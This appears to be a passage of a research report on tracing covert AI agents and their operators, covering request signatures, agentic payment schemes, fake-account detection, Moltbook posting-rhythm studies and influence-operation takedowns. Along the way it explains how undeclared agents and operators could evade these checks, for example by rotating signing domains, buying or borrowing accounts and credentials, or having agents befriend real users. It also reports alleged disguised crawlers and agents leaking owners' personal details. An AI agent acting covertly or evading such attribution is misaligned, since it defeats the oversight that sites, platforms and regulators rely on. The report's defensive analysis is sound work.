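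The campus network in *DPMon* protects its users by replacing their addresses with anonymous identifiers. This allows research on overall traffic but removes the information an investigator needs to find an operator.

Where the law allows it, a provider could instead record only the lines out of one suspected data centre. Narrowing the search this way would affect far fewer people and make each flag more reliable. Somebody would first need a reason to suspect that data centre, such as a whistleblower's report or a group of unexplained visits in several websites' logs.

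## Signed identities for declared agents

Some developers have their agents sign each request they send to a website, which makes the agents easy to identify. OpenAI already does this for ChatGPT's agent. Investigators could set the signed visits aside and look for undeclared agents among the rest, but this would work only if nearly all declared agents signed their requests, and they are far from doing so.

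### How an agent signs a request

To sign messages, a developer creates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. Its software uses the private key to compute a signature from the text of a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the text. Nobody can feasibly produce a matching signature without the private key, and the check fails if anyone changes the text.

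Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard for doing this with web traffic. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, build it on RFC 9421, an existing standard for signing parts of an HTTP request. Suppose an agent wants to know which tables a restaurant has free on Friday. Its developer has already put the public key in a directory at a fixed place on its own domain. The agent then sends a request like this one, which is made up and has its long codes shortened:

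```
GET /tables?day=friday&people=4 HTTP/1.1
Host: bistro.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://dinner-agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "@method" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796083200; expires=1796083500;
    keyid="k7Qx...9fE"; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:mD4t...Zw==:
```

The Signature-Agent line gives the domain where the developer publishes its key. The Signature-Input line lists what the agent has signed, here the restaurant's domain (@authority), the type of request (@method), the page (@path) and the Signature-Agent line. The two times, in seconds since the start of 1970, make this signature valid for five minutes. The keyid is a short code computed from the public key.

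The agent copies the listed parts and settings into a short text and signs that text. The restaurant's site, or the delivery network in front of it, then does four things:

1. It fetches the key directory from the domain in the Signature-Agent line, unless it has a recent copy.
2. It finds the key that matches the keyid.
3. It confirms that the signature has not expired.
4. It rebuilds the short text from the request that arrived and checks the signature against it.

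If all of this works, the site knows that somebody with a key published at dinner-agent.example signed those parts of the request. If the directory is offline, the site cannot tell whether the signature is valid. The June version of the draft has a separate result, "unverified", for such cases.

The signature protects only the listed parts. @path covers the URL only up to the question mark, so someone who intercepted this request could reuse its signature within the five minutes to ask about a different day. The signature also doesn't protect the contents of a submitted form unless the agent adds a code computed from them.

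Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. Mastercard's *Level 1 Agentic Commerce* tells online shops to reject any signature valid for more than eight minutes. But the guide's own sample request and its example from ChatGPT both have signatures valid for an hour, so a shop that followed the advice would reject them. A failed check is therefore weak evidence of an impostor, since it may come from a genuine agent with the wrong settings.

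A signed request can be better evidence than an ordinary log entry, because the website doesn't have the private key and couldn't have forged the signature. The site would need to save the whole signature along with the public key, since developers sometimes replace their keys.

### How an agent signs a purchase

Visa's and Mastercard's schemes use Web Bot Auth but require developers to register their agents first. Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce* explains how Cloudflare checks agents' signatures on behalf of shops.

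Suppose a customer asks a Visa-registered agent to buy running shoes for under $120. Visa has already vetted the agent's provider, through a process that Visa's *Security and Trust* calls "Know Your Agent", and has listed the agent's public key in its directory. The customer authorises the purchase, perhaps with a fingerprint. Visa then gives the agent's platform a token, a substitute card number that might work only once or only at one shop.

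While the agent looks at shoes, it signs its requests with a tag for browsing. At the checkout, it switches to a tag for paying:

```
POST /checkout HTTP/1.1
Host: shoes.example
Signature-Input: sig2=("@authority" "@path");
    created=1796083200; expires=1796083500;
    keyid="p3Vd...8sM"; alg="ed25519";
    nonce="Yk2b...Q=="; tag="agent-payer-auth"
Signature: sig2=:Hr9c...Aw==:
```

Cloudflare checks the key, times, tag and signature. It also rejects the request if it has recently seen the same nonce, a random value that the agent uses only once, which stops anyone from copying the request and sending it again. To pay, the agent types the token into the shop's normal card field, and the shop's payment processor exchanges it with Visa for the real card details.

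Mastercard Agent Pay works in a similar way. Fourez (2025) writes in *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* that a shop can also receive data on what the customer wanted, including the basket, spending limits and how long the permission lasts.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) focuses on proving that the customer agreed. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for secure logins, describes its two signed records, called mandates. One covers what the customer wants to buy and the other how to pay. Each begins as an "open" mandate containing the customer's limits, such as running shoes for under $120. When the agent finds a pair for $95, it produces a "closed" mandate for that exact purchase.

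If the customer is away, the agent signs the closed mandate. According to Eco, the customer's open mandate includes the agent's public key, so the shop and the payment companies can check that this agent had permission and that $95 is within the limit. UCP, a shopping protocol that can carry AP2 mandates, also requires the checkout mandate to include the shop's signed terms, so neither side can easily change its account of the terms in a dispute.

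| Scheme | Agent | User | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Holds a key published at a particular address | Nothing | Nothing |
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | Is registered with Visa and is browsing or paying at this shop | May supply an email address, loyalty number or other identifier | The agent signs that it is authorised to browse or pay |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | Is registered with Mastercard | May identify a returning customer | May supply the basket and limits |
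| AP2 | Holds the key named in the customer's mandate | Holds the key that signed the mandate | The customer's signed limits on the purchase |

Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) presents the agent's signature as proof that it has the user's permission. But the agent signs the request itself, so the shop relies partly on Visa's vetting. AP2 provides stronger evidence of consent because the customer signs the limits. Mastercard and Google have since developed a similar system called Verifiable Intent, which links the customer's identity and instructions to the final purchase.

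These schemes could give an investigator a name, an instruction and a payment, which is far more than a web log contains. But Verifiable Intent shows each company only the data it needs, so the investigator might have to ask several companies. An undeclared agent can avoid the schemes by paying with an ordinary card. Mastercard bars certified agents from using cards that customers have saved with a shop, because the bank could not tell that an agent had made the purchase.

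### Adoption in late 2026

ChatGPT's agent is the clearest example of a product that signs its requests. Mastercard says shops can identify most commercial agents by their signatures, but ChatGPT is the only one it names. It also acknowledges that some legitimate agents don't sign yet. *web-bot-auth*, a technical explainer, reports that Google is only experimenting with signatures for its agent.

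More companies are ready to check signatures. The explainer lists Cloudflare, Amazon's web firewall and the hosting company Vercel, and Mastercard adds the content delivery networks Akamai and Fastly. None of these sources gives the share of agent traffic that is signed. Meunier and Major say only that most HTTP requests are unsigned.

Mastercard reports live purchases by agents in several markets, including Thailand and Latin America, but doesn't give the number of purchases. AP2, a protocol that Google has handed to the FIDO Alliance, is at an earlier stage. In July 2026, Lumar's *AP2* described the protocol's adoption as "early pilots", with named users running it only in trials or as an optional feature.

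The Web Bot Auth standard is late. The IETF set up a working group for it in October 2025, and the group's history page, IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, shows that the group was supposed to send its specifications to the IETF's steering group by April 30, 2026. At the start of September, the group still had not sent the main specification, which was a working draft.

The details are also still changing. Between June and September, Meunier and Major made the Signature-Agent line compulsory and dropped their recommendation that agents include a nonce. The group's July agenda (IETF, 2026) allotted 40 minutes each to their draft and a proposal called "Anonymous Bot Authentication". A scheme that let bots authenticate without naming themselves might suit privacy-minded users, but it would be much less useful for attribution.

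### Finding undeclared agents by elimination

Suppose that a site receives 1,000,000 visits from agents, and that 100 of them come from undeclared programs that never sign. The value of a missing signature then depends on how many of the other 999,900 visits carry one:

| Honest visits that are signed | Signed visits | Unsigned honest visits | Unsigned undeclared visits | Chance that an unsigned visit is undeclared |
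|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,990 | 899,910 | 100 | 0.01% |
| 50% | 499,950 | 499,950 | 100 | 0.02% |
| 90% | 899,910 | 99,990 | 100 | 0.1% |
| 99% | 989,901 | 9,999 | 100 | 1% |
| 99.9% | 998,900 | 1,000 | 100 | 9% |
| 99.99% | 999,800 | 100 | 100 | 50% |

If a share $s$ of honest visits carry a signature and no undeclared ones do, a missing signature multiplies the odds that a visit is undeclared by

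$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

If honest agents sign 50% of their visits, a missing signature only doubles the odds that an agent is covert. They would have to sign about 99.9% of their visits for a missing signature to be as informative as one flag from the detector in the earlier base-rate example.

Open-source agents make such a high rate unlikely. Mastercard tells shops to expect unsigned visits from agents like OpenClaw that customers run for themselves, and not to block them merely because they lack a card network's credentials. Hobbyists could sign with their own keys, but many would have little reason to.

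The table also assumes that the site can already tell agents from people, who don't sign their visits either. Suppose the site also gets 10 million human visits and mistakes 0.1% of them for agent visits. That adds 10,000 visits to the unsigned group. Even if honest agents signed 99.99% of the time, only about 1% of that group would come from undeclared agents, instead of 50%.

Meunier and Major write that a site learns nothing about a sender from a missing signature. Statistically, this is slightly too strong, because a missing signature does shift the odds a little, but treating it as uninformative is a sensible rule for a website deciding whom to block.

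Finding covert agents by elimination is more promising within a small group. If a regulator required every agent in one data centre to sign its requests, unsigned requests from that centre's addresses would be worth investigating, as long as the investigator could rule out people and scripted bots as the source.

A covert operator could also sign its agents' requests, since anyone can register a domain and publish a key on it. Meunier and Major say their protocol is for honest bots that want sites to recognise them. Signing would still be risky for the operator, because sites could compare their logs and link every visit made under the same domain. The operator could keep changing domains, which the protocol does not try to prevent. Repeatedly getting new agents through a card network's vetting would probably be harder.

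### Impersonation of known agents

Signatures are much better at exposing impostors than headers or IP addresses. Headers are easy to fake and many customers share a cloud company's addresses, but an impostor can't create a valid new signature without the private key. If a developer signs all of its agent's requests, an unsigned request in that agent's name is probably fake, though a badly configured proxy might have removed the signature.

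The site has to check the key and the domain together. If it looks up the key alone, it may accept a stranger's valid key as belonging to a famous company. The company would have no way of noticing, because the site would never contact the company's directory.

A developer can remove a stolen key from its directory, but sites may go on accepting it until their saved copies expire, which could take a day in the draft's example.

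Even a genuine signature doesn't identify everyone involved in a request. If a company's agent uses a browser rented from another firm, both companies can sign the same request. Their signatures show that each took part, but not that either authorised the other. They also don't identify the person who gave the agent its task.

### Companies accused of disguising their bots

A company can sign or openly name some of its bots while running others covertly. IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) proposes a public card on which a signer would state its identity, purpose and expected rate of requests. An investigator could compare the card with a website's logs, but only for traffic the company chose to sign.

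In August 2025, Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of using disguised crawlers alongside its declared ones. Cloudflare had set up new websites that no search engine listed, with instructions for all bots to stay away. When it asked Perplexity about these sites, the answers contained details from their pages. Cloudflare said that when sites blocked the declared crawlers, Perplexity fetched pages from addresses outside its published list, using software that looked like Chrome on a Mac. It estimated this traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day.

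Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused its traffic with traffic from BrowserBase, a company that rents cloud browsers to many customers. Perplexity also argued that opening a page to answer a user's question is different from crawling the web.

The answers about the hidden websites are strong evidence that Perplexity obtained those pages somehow, because the details were available almost nowhere else. The daily total is weaker evidence because Cloudflare had to attribute similar-looking requests across its network to one company, and customers of the same browser service can look alike. A planted page avoids that problem because the investigator can see its content in the product's answers, but this works only if the suspected operator has a product that outsiders can question.

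Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser with a built-in agent that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised the agent's visits as ordinary Chrome browsing. Perplexity argued that the agent acts for the customer, with the customer's permission, and so doesn't need to identify itself separately. In March 2026 a federal judge granted a preliminary injunction against Comet's access to Amazon accounts, and an appeals court soon paused the injunction. Amazon could have used a signature to identify Comet's visits, but the court would still have had to decide whether a customer's permission was enough to allow them.

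## Fake-account detection and accounts run by agents

An undeclared agent has no reason to sign its requests, but it will often have to open an account to post, message people or buy things. Platforms have long looked for Sybil accounts, which one party controls but presents as separate users. Their methods can find large groups of fake accounts, but showing that AI agents run a group, or naming the operator, is much harder.

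### What an account leaves behind

If an agent opens twenty accounts on a forum, each step adds a record that might link the accounts, though most links also have innocent explanations.

| Record | What might link the accounts | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Email address or phone number | Several accounts give the same number | A family shares a phone |
| Device | The same unusual browser fingerprint | A library computer |
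| IP address | Sign-ups from one address within minutes | A university or mobile network |
| CAPTCHA | Nearly identical solving times | An easy puzzle |
| Profile | Reused photos or numbered names | A popular stock photo |
| Contacts | The accounts mostly befriend each other | A club joins together |
| Posting times | The accounts act seconds apart | People react to the same news |

The early steps are cheap to get past. *SoK*, by Alvisi, Clement and colleagues, puts the price of beating a CAPTCHA at a fraction of a cent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to build software to beat CAPTCHAs.

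Platforms also train classifiers on profiles and activity, but fake accounts vary a lot. In *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues cite an experiment in which Facebook's automated system caught only 20% of the fakes researchers had planted, and users had reported almost all of the ones it caught. User reports are not very reliable either. At Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, only about 5% of reported accounts were fake.

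### How friendships expose fake accounts

An operator can create any number of friendships among fake accounts, but a link to a real account needs a real person's agreement. *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2008) bases its detection method on this difference. A large group of fakes should be linked to real accounts by only a few friendships, known as attack edges. A short random walk, which moves from each account to a randomly chosen friend, will therefore probably not cross an attack edge if it starts at a real account.

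With $n$ real accounts and $g$ attack edges, a walk of $l$ steps from a random real account enters the fake region with a probability of at most

$$\frac{gl}{n}$$

For a million real accounts, 1,000 attack edges and a 20-step walk, this is 2%, regardless of the number of fake accounts. With 50,000 attack edges, it rises to 100%, so the formula no longer guarantees anything.

In SybilGuard, each account has a fixed table that determines which link a walk leaves by, based on the link it arrived on. Two walks that cross the same link in the same direction therefore stay together from then on. A real account accepts a newcomer if their walks meet. The fakes' walks can reach the real accounts only through the attack edges, which are the links between fake and real accounts. Walks that cross the same attack edge merge, and this limits how many fakes can get accepted. In a simulated network of a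 million real accounts, the limit was about 2,000 fakes per attack edge.

*SybilLimit*, by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, reduced the number of fake accounts accepted per attack edge (a link between a fake account and a real person) to about 10 by using many short walks instead of long ones. This number grows slowly with the size of the network, at most in proportion to $\log n$. In a network of a million real accounts, an attacker would need nearly 100,000 attack edges before the accepted fakes outnumbered the real accounts, compared with about 500 under SybilGuard.

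Both systems let users check each other without a central authority. Cao and colleagues designed SybilRank for a company that can see the whole network. It gives some points, called trust, to accounts that staff have checked. At each step, every account divides its trust equally among its friends:

$$T^{(i)}(v)=\sum_{u\,\text{linked to}\,v}\frac{T^{(i-1)}(u)}{\deg(u)}$$

Here $T^{(i)}(v)$ is the trust of account $v$ after $i$ steps, and $\deg(u)$ is $u$'s number of friends. SybilRank stops after roughly $\log n$ steps, divides each account's trust by its number of friends, and ranks the accounts by the result.

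In an example network, four real accounts, A to D, are all friends with each other, and so are four fakes, W to Z. The only attack edge joins D and W. Staff have checked A, which starts with 432 points.

| Account | Friends | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Final points per friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 132 | 80 | 26.7 |
| B and C (each) | 3 | 144 | 84 | 96 | 32.0 |
| D | 4 | 144 | 96 | 109 | 27.3 |
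| W (fake) | 4 | 0 | 36 | 24 | 6.0 |
| X, Y and Z (fake, each) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 3.0 |

After three steps, every real account scores at least four times as high as any fake. The process must stop early because, if it went on indefinitely, all eight accounts would end up with about 16.6 points per friend.

Cao and colleagues ran SybilRank on Tuenti's full network of 11 million users, recorded in August 2011. Inspectors checked samples from the bottom of the ranking and found that about 90% of the lowest 200,000 accounts were fake. The researchers estimate that staff could find these roughly 180,000 fakes in about 570 hours, compared with 10,300 hours using user reports. Just above the lowest 200,000, the share of fakes dropped to about 50% and then 10%. Cao and colleagues explain that fakes with many real friends can rank high.

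### When fake accounts make real friends

Suppose that each fake in the eight-account example persuades one real account to befriend it, so that W links to A, X to B, Y to C and Z to D. The ranking is then useless, because after three steps W has the same score as B, C and D, and the other three fakes tie with A, the account that staff had checked.

Alvisi and colleagues found something similar in real data. They took a Facebook network of 63,392 accounts, added a copy of it to represent the fakes, and had the fakes try to befriend real users. They then estimated the network's conductance, which is low if some large group has few links to the rest compared with its total number of links. When 1% of the attempts succeeded, conductance fell from 0.020 to 0.005, a clear sign of a bottleneck. When 10% succeeded, it was back at 0.020, even though the fakes averaged only 1.3 real friends each.

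SybilRank relies on the assumption that operators make fake accounts cheaply and so can't befriend many real people. Language models weaken that assumption because one operator can run thousands of patient, personal conversations. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) studied this kind of trust-building for romance scams. Participants talked to a human or an AI partner for seven days. They trusted the AI more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human. Accepting a stranger's friend request is a different decision from trusting a partner in a study, but it probably requires less trust.

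Newer detection methods use how real people respond to fakes. *Integro* predicts which users are likely to befriend fakes and gives their links less weight, and it ranked accounts better than SybilRank when both ran at Tuenti. SybilEdge, which *Friend or Faux* (2020) tested on Facebook, classifies a new account by who receives its friend requests and how those people respond. Its AUROC was above 0.9 even for accounts that had sent only a few requests. Both methods should work less well against agents that befriend careful users as easily as careless ones.

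Some fake accounts have no links to other fakes. Cao and colleagues cite a study of the Chinese network RenRen in which this was true of 70% of the detected fakes. An undeclared program with fifty well-kept accounts might also have no links between them. If its agents mostly use shops, email and cloud services, there may be no friendships to analyse.

### Synthetic identities

Banks and lenders ask for more than an email address, so an operator may invent a customer. A synthetic identity combines real and made-up personal details, such as a genuine social security number with a false name and date of birth. According to the Federal Reserve, criminals then make transactions at several institutions to build a credible history and get more credit. It warns that generative AI lets them handle all of an invented customer's dealings with a bank, and do this for many such customers.

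The size of the problem is uncertain. The Federal Reserve estimated that synthetic identities cost US financial institutions $20 billion in 2020. Biometric Update's *Report finds synthetic identity fraud becoming biggest fraud threat in 2026* gives much lower figures of $1.8 billion for 2020 and $2.94 billion for 2025, a rise of about 10% a year, but these cover only unsecured credit in the United States. They come from research by Datos Insights and Mitek, a company that sells identity checks. The Federal Reserve also cites an outside report that synthetic identity fraud grew eightfold worldwide in 2025, so the two reports clearly measure different things.

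No single check catches every synthetic identity. The Federal Reserve recommends combining automated analysis with manual review and sharing information with other companies. For example, software might flag six applicants who gave the same phone number, and an employee might then ask why a 45-year-old has a credit history that began last year. Another lender may have seen the same Social Security number under a different name.

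When a borrower stops paying, lenders may also mistake synthetic identity fraud for ordinary bad debt. The Federal Reserve's *Data strategy for reporting synthetic identity fraud* recommends reviewing such losses to check whether the borrower existed. A covert agent program that paid its bills would not trigger this review.

Even a confirmed synthetic identity is only weak evidence that an AI agent is running the account. Criminals used synthetic identities long before agents could fill in forms, and a company secretly running agents might find it easier to use a real employee's name.

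### Posting rhythm on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Nearly all its accounts claimed to be agents, and researchers wanted to know which ones people were steering.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts. Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, which wakes them at set intervals to read the site and decide whether to post. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly regular intervals, while a person giving it orders would disturb the rhythm. The measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean:

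$$\text{CoV}=\frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

An agent with gaps of 4, 3, 5 and 4 hours between posts has a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.18. With gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, the mean is still 4 hours but the CoV is 1.3. Li treated values below 0.5 as autonomous and values above 1 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were unclear. Another 46,094 accounts, 82% of the total, had too few posts to classify.

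A basic problem with the method is that an agent can wake up and decide not to post. If it wakes exactly every four hours and posts with probability $p$ each time, its CoV is $\sqrt{1-p}$. An agent that posts one time in four would score 0.87 and count as unclear, although no human is directing it. To count as autonomous, it would have to post more than 75% of the times it wakes.

Bursts and interruptions can push the CoV above 1, but skipped posts alone can't. *Autoreflection* (2026) notes that an agent may also act off schedule because someone mentioned it, a request failed and had to be retried, or its owner's laptop shut down. The paper concludes that irregular timing can't prove that a person was involved, although regular timing can prove automation. Even regular timing doesn't distinguish an AI agent from a scripted bot.

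The rhythm of visits is also uncertain. Li describes a wait of at least four hours between visits, while *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 30-minute default. *Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) found no dominant four-hour cycle across the site.

Zerhoudi and colleagues also measured the gaps between actions for 100 of the most active accounts. Ninety-nine had irregular gaps, yet they were plainly automated. The busiest had taken 58,995 actions, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. Heavy automation can therefore produce a very uneven rhythm. These figures include comments, while Li counted only posts, so the results are not directly comparable.

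Li had no accounts known to be autonomous or human-steered to test the method on, and relied mainly on a shutdown of Moltbook after a security breach. When the site came back, owners had to reconnect their agents. Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours were irregular, and takes this as confirmation that human-steered accounts returned first. But elsewhere Li says agents running on a schedule resumed before people did. Li also says the shutdown lasted 44 hours but gives start and end times about 68 hours apart, and the data include comments from a day in between.

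*Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) looks for coordinated puppet accounts on the same site rather than for human steering. It checks for unusual traffic, bursts of activity, copied text and synchronised posting, and finds at least one of these signs in 66.1% of the agents in its data. An agent that nobody is steering can also act in bursts, so neither this figure nor Li's 54.8% reliably estimates how many accounts people were steering.

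Agents' autonomy is also a matter of degree. *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that owners write the files that shape what their agents believe, how they talk and which topics they discuss. An agent that posts on a perfectly regular schedule may still be repeating its owner's sales pitch.

### Proof of personhood

If platforms can't reliably spot fake accounts, they could ask each user to prove that they are a person. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to do this without revealing the user's identity. An issuer, perhaps a government, would give each person at most one credential. The credential would produce a different pseudonym for each website, so a site could limit each person to one account, but two sites could not tell that they shared a user.

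Limiting how many agents each person can register matters more than verifying their owners. Moltbook asked owners to verify their agents by email and with a post on X, but let one person register many. Li reports that, according to the security company Wiz, about 17,000 human accounts were behind 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each.

One objection is that someone has to verify everyone's identity. Years before this proposal, the SybilGuard paper warned that an authority trusted by users worldwide would be hard to find, and that demands for sensitive information could scare people away. A credential that hides users' identities from websites still requires them to identify themselves to the issuer, and people without identity documents might be unable to get one.

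People could also lend or sell their credentials. If 1,000 people each accepted $50, an operator could open 1,000 accounts for $50,000. That cost would ruin many spam businesses, but a large AI developer would hardly notice it, and could also ask its employees to lend their credentials for free. A face scan at every login would make lending harder, but it would be intrusive, and the lender could still log in and then let an agent take over.

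Separate pseudonyms would protect privacy by stopping websites from linking one person's accounts, but they would also stop an investigator from using the credential to follow an agent from site to site.

### Who runs a group of accounts

A group of linked accounts is good evidence of coordination, but the accounts may still have several operators. Li found four Moltbook accounts that wrote 32.4% of the comments in the original sample. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of their comments with readable timestamps came on a single day. Li concludes that one person controlled all four. The timing strongly suggests a shared script, but their comments were more varied than usual, which Li acknowledges is evidence against a single operator. Several customers of one spam service might leave the same pattern.

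The person who opened an account may not be the one using it. Cao and colleagues cite a report that 1.5 million fake or stolen Facebook accounts were for sale in February 2010. If an operator buys accounts, the phone numbers and addresses from sign-up lead to the seller. Later logins and payments are better evidence of who is using the accounts now.

Ownership records can mislead too. Wiz could count the owners of Moltbook's agents only because the site had left its database open. The same flaw exposed the agents' access keys, which let outsiders post as any agent, so an owner's name in the database didn't prove who had written a particular post.

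An agent's posting hours might suggest where its operator is. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) found that the 20 most active Moltbook agents were all busier at some times of day than others, and several concentrated most of their activity in two to six hours. These hours might reflect the operator's time zone, or just when the agent's computer was switched on.

The agents' posts can be more revealing. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, found that 34.6% of the Moltbook agents they studied had disclosed personal information about their owners, such as jobs, health or finances. The agents also resembled their owners in topics and writing style more than they resembled random users. These owners had publicly linked their X accounts, so the researchers already knew whom to compare. An investigator looking for a hidden operator would first need a list of suspects,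 but an agent's remark about its operator's employer could help to supply one.

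## Takedowns of influence operations as a precedent for attribution

A covert influence operation tries to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. Meta has published reports on such operations since 2017, often naming the people or companies responsible, so it has a lot of experience tracing groups of fake accounts to their operators. AI companies now publish similar reports, but they work mainly from their own logs of what customers typed. If a developer secretly ran its own model, nobody outside the company would have those logs.

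### What Meta prohibits

Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy, which its investigators enforce, covers deception by a network of accounts, Pages or groups under the same control. Meta calls this deception coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB) when it is especially sophisticated, false identities are central to it, and the operators try to evade detection or look authentic. The policy applies regardless of what the accounts post, so a network of invented people can break it even if all their posts are true.

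An earlier version of Meta's policy on coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) applied only to operations that mainly sought to manipulate public debate. Meta has since dropped that condition, so a thousand AI agents posing as satisfied customers of an insurer could now count as CIB. Meta has also dropped a separate category for operations attributable to a government. Its current rule on foreign interference depends only on whether the operators are in a different country from their audience, so Meta can enforce it without knowing who is paying them.

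Meta had disrupted networks from 81 countries by August 2026, according to its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026). Of these networks, 53 came from Russia, 41 from Iran and 14 from China.

### From a first lead to a takedown

The first lead often comes from outside the platform. Meta (2025) described two cases, one that began with a tip from Google's threat intelligence group and another that began with Meta's own investigation. In a 2026 fraud case, a US centre that coordinates work on elder fraud gave Meta suspicious email addresses that led it to more than 2,000 accounts.

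Investigators then look for other accounts under the same control, using the same kinds of links as Sybil detection. Starting from a lead makes these links much more informative, because coincidences are common on a large platform. If a million unrelated accounts each posted once a day at a random time, any given pair would post within a minute of each other on about 1 day in 720. The chance of this happening on three days out of 30 would be about 1 in 100,000. An investigator who started with one suspicious account would therefore find about ten innocent matches, while one who compared every account with every other would find about five million matching pairs.

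Real people also react to the same news, so the true number of coincidences would be higher. A person could check ten accounts by hand, perhaps by looking for a shared phone number.

Linking the network to a place or an organisation is harder. OpenAI's *Operation “VAGue Focus”* (2025) reports that the users wrote in Chinese and were mostly active during business hours in mainland China. Taiwan and Singapore share that time zone and also have many Chinese speakers, so this evidence is suggestive at best. It would be even weaker for agents that work through the night.

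After investigators have mapped the network, Meta removes all of it at once, which makes it harder for the operators to come back. It may leave up genuine groups that the operators had joined or taken over. Meta then publishes its findings and shares technical indicators, which other companies can search for in their own records to help them recognise the same operation. These indicators don't usually show who employs the operators.

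Removal often fails to stop influence operations. Doppelganger, a Russian operation that Meta first reported in 2022, suddenly went quiet on Meta's platforms early in 2026 and returned a month later with the same tactics. The organisations behind it had also started several smaller campaigns that worked differently.

### What the confidence words mean

Attributions usually come with a phrase such as "very likely", which expresses a probability, or "high confidence", which describes how good the evidence and reasoning are. Intelligence Community Directive 203, the standard that US intelligence analysts use, defines "very likely" as a probability of 80% to 95%. An analyst with only one plausible informant might judge a claim likely, but with low confidence. Companies borrow this vocabulary without necessarily using the same numbers.

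In *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), OpenAI judged that accounts promoting a fake Israeli think tank, the International Burke Institute, were very likely Russian in origin. The users wrote their prompts in Russian, connected through VPNs and told ChatGPT to hide linguistic clues. Those instructions are good evidence of deception, but only OpenAI could see them. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Meta acted against related accounts on Facebook and Instagram after reviewing information from OpenAI.

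A confidence phrase also applies to only one claim. Investigators may be nearly certain that one group controls a set of accounts and fairly sure of its country, but unable to name its employer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives internal labels, called Generative Threat Groups, to the actors the company tracks. Such a label lets analysts add evidence about the same group for months without guessing its name.

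### The operators who reported to their bosses through ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 8, 2026) describes a Russian operation and an Iranian one. The Russian operators targeted Latin America, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to unnamed superiors. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

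In those reports, OpenAI could read the operators' own description of the operation. They had set up a research organisation called the Social Research Center, run through a fake person named Mia Clark, whose employees in Latin America apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The operators also claimed to have impersonated an education authority in Lima in an email telling schools to hold events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) found that a Peruvian outlet had reported one such event. The outlet's report confirms that the event took place, but its readers could not have learned from it that Russians had sent the email.

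OpenAI placed the operators in Russia. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, explains that they wrote mostly in Russian and used VPNs because OpenAI does not allow access from the country. The language is better evidence in the operators' private reports than it would be in a public post. Anyone can write in Russian to mislead an investigator, but the operators would have had little reason to keep doing so in reports they presumably expected nobody else to read.

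The link to a particular organisation is much weaker. OpenAI saw signs of a connection to Politology, a reported successor to the influence network of the late Russian oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that the operators had repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and that they had claimed credit for actions already linked to it, including a false story that Argentina's president had bought Cartier collars for his dogs.

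However, OpenAI found that the same operators took credit with their bosses for events they had nothing to do with, so they may have lied about Politology's work too. OpenAI could not determine whether one organisation was behind both operations.

Payment records might settle the attribution. In July, INPACT, a group that tracks Russian influence, published invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions tied to a Politology coordinator in the Central African Republic. INPACT did not link the subscriptions to the accounts that OpenAI later banned. A match between an invoice and one of those accounts would be far stronger evidence than a boast about dog collars.

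The Iranian operators wrote mostly in Persian and used ChatGPT to polish articles and pitch them to editors under seven invented names. OpenAI found nearly 100 of these articles in about a dozen outlets, published from July 2025 to October 2026. That is roughly one article per name per month, a believable pace for a freelancer. Each editor had emails from one or more of the seven names, but OpenAI could see that the same group of accounts was handling all of them. OpenAI thought the work looked like a firm running campaigns for hire, but it could not identify the firm or its client.

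Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that using AI as a shortcut had helped get the Russians caught. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another group that made the same mistake. It asked ChatGPT to polish its work reports, and the reports revealed how the group tried to keep its operation secret.

### How Doppelganger got an operator's name

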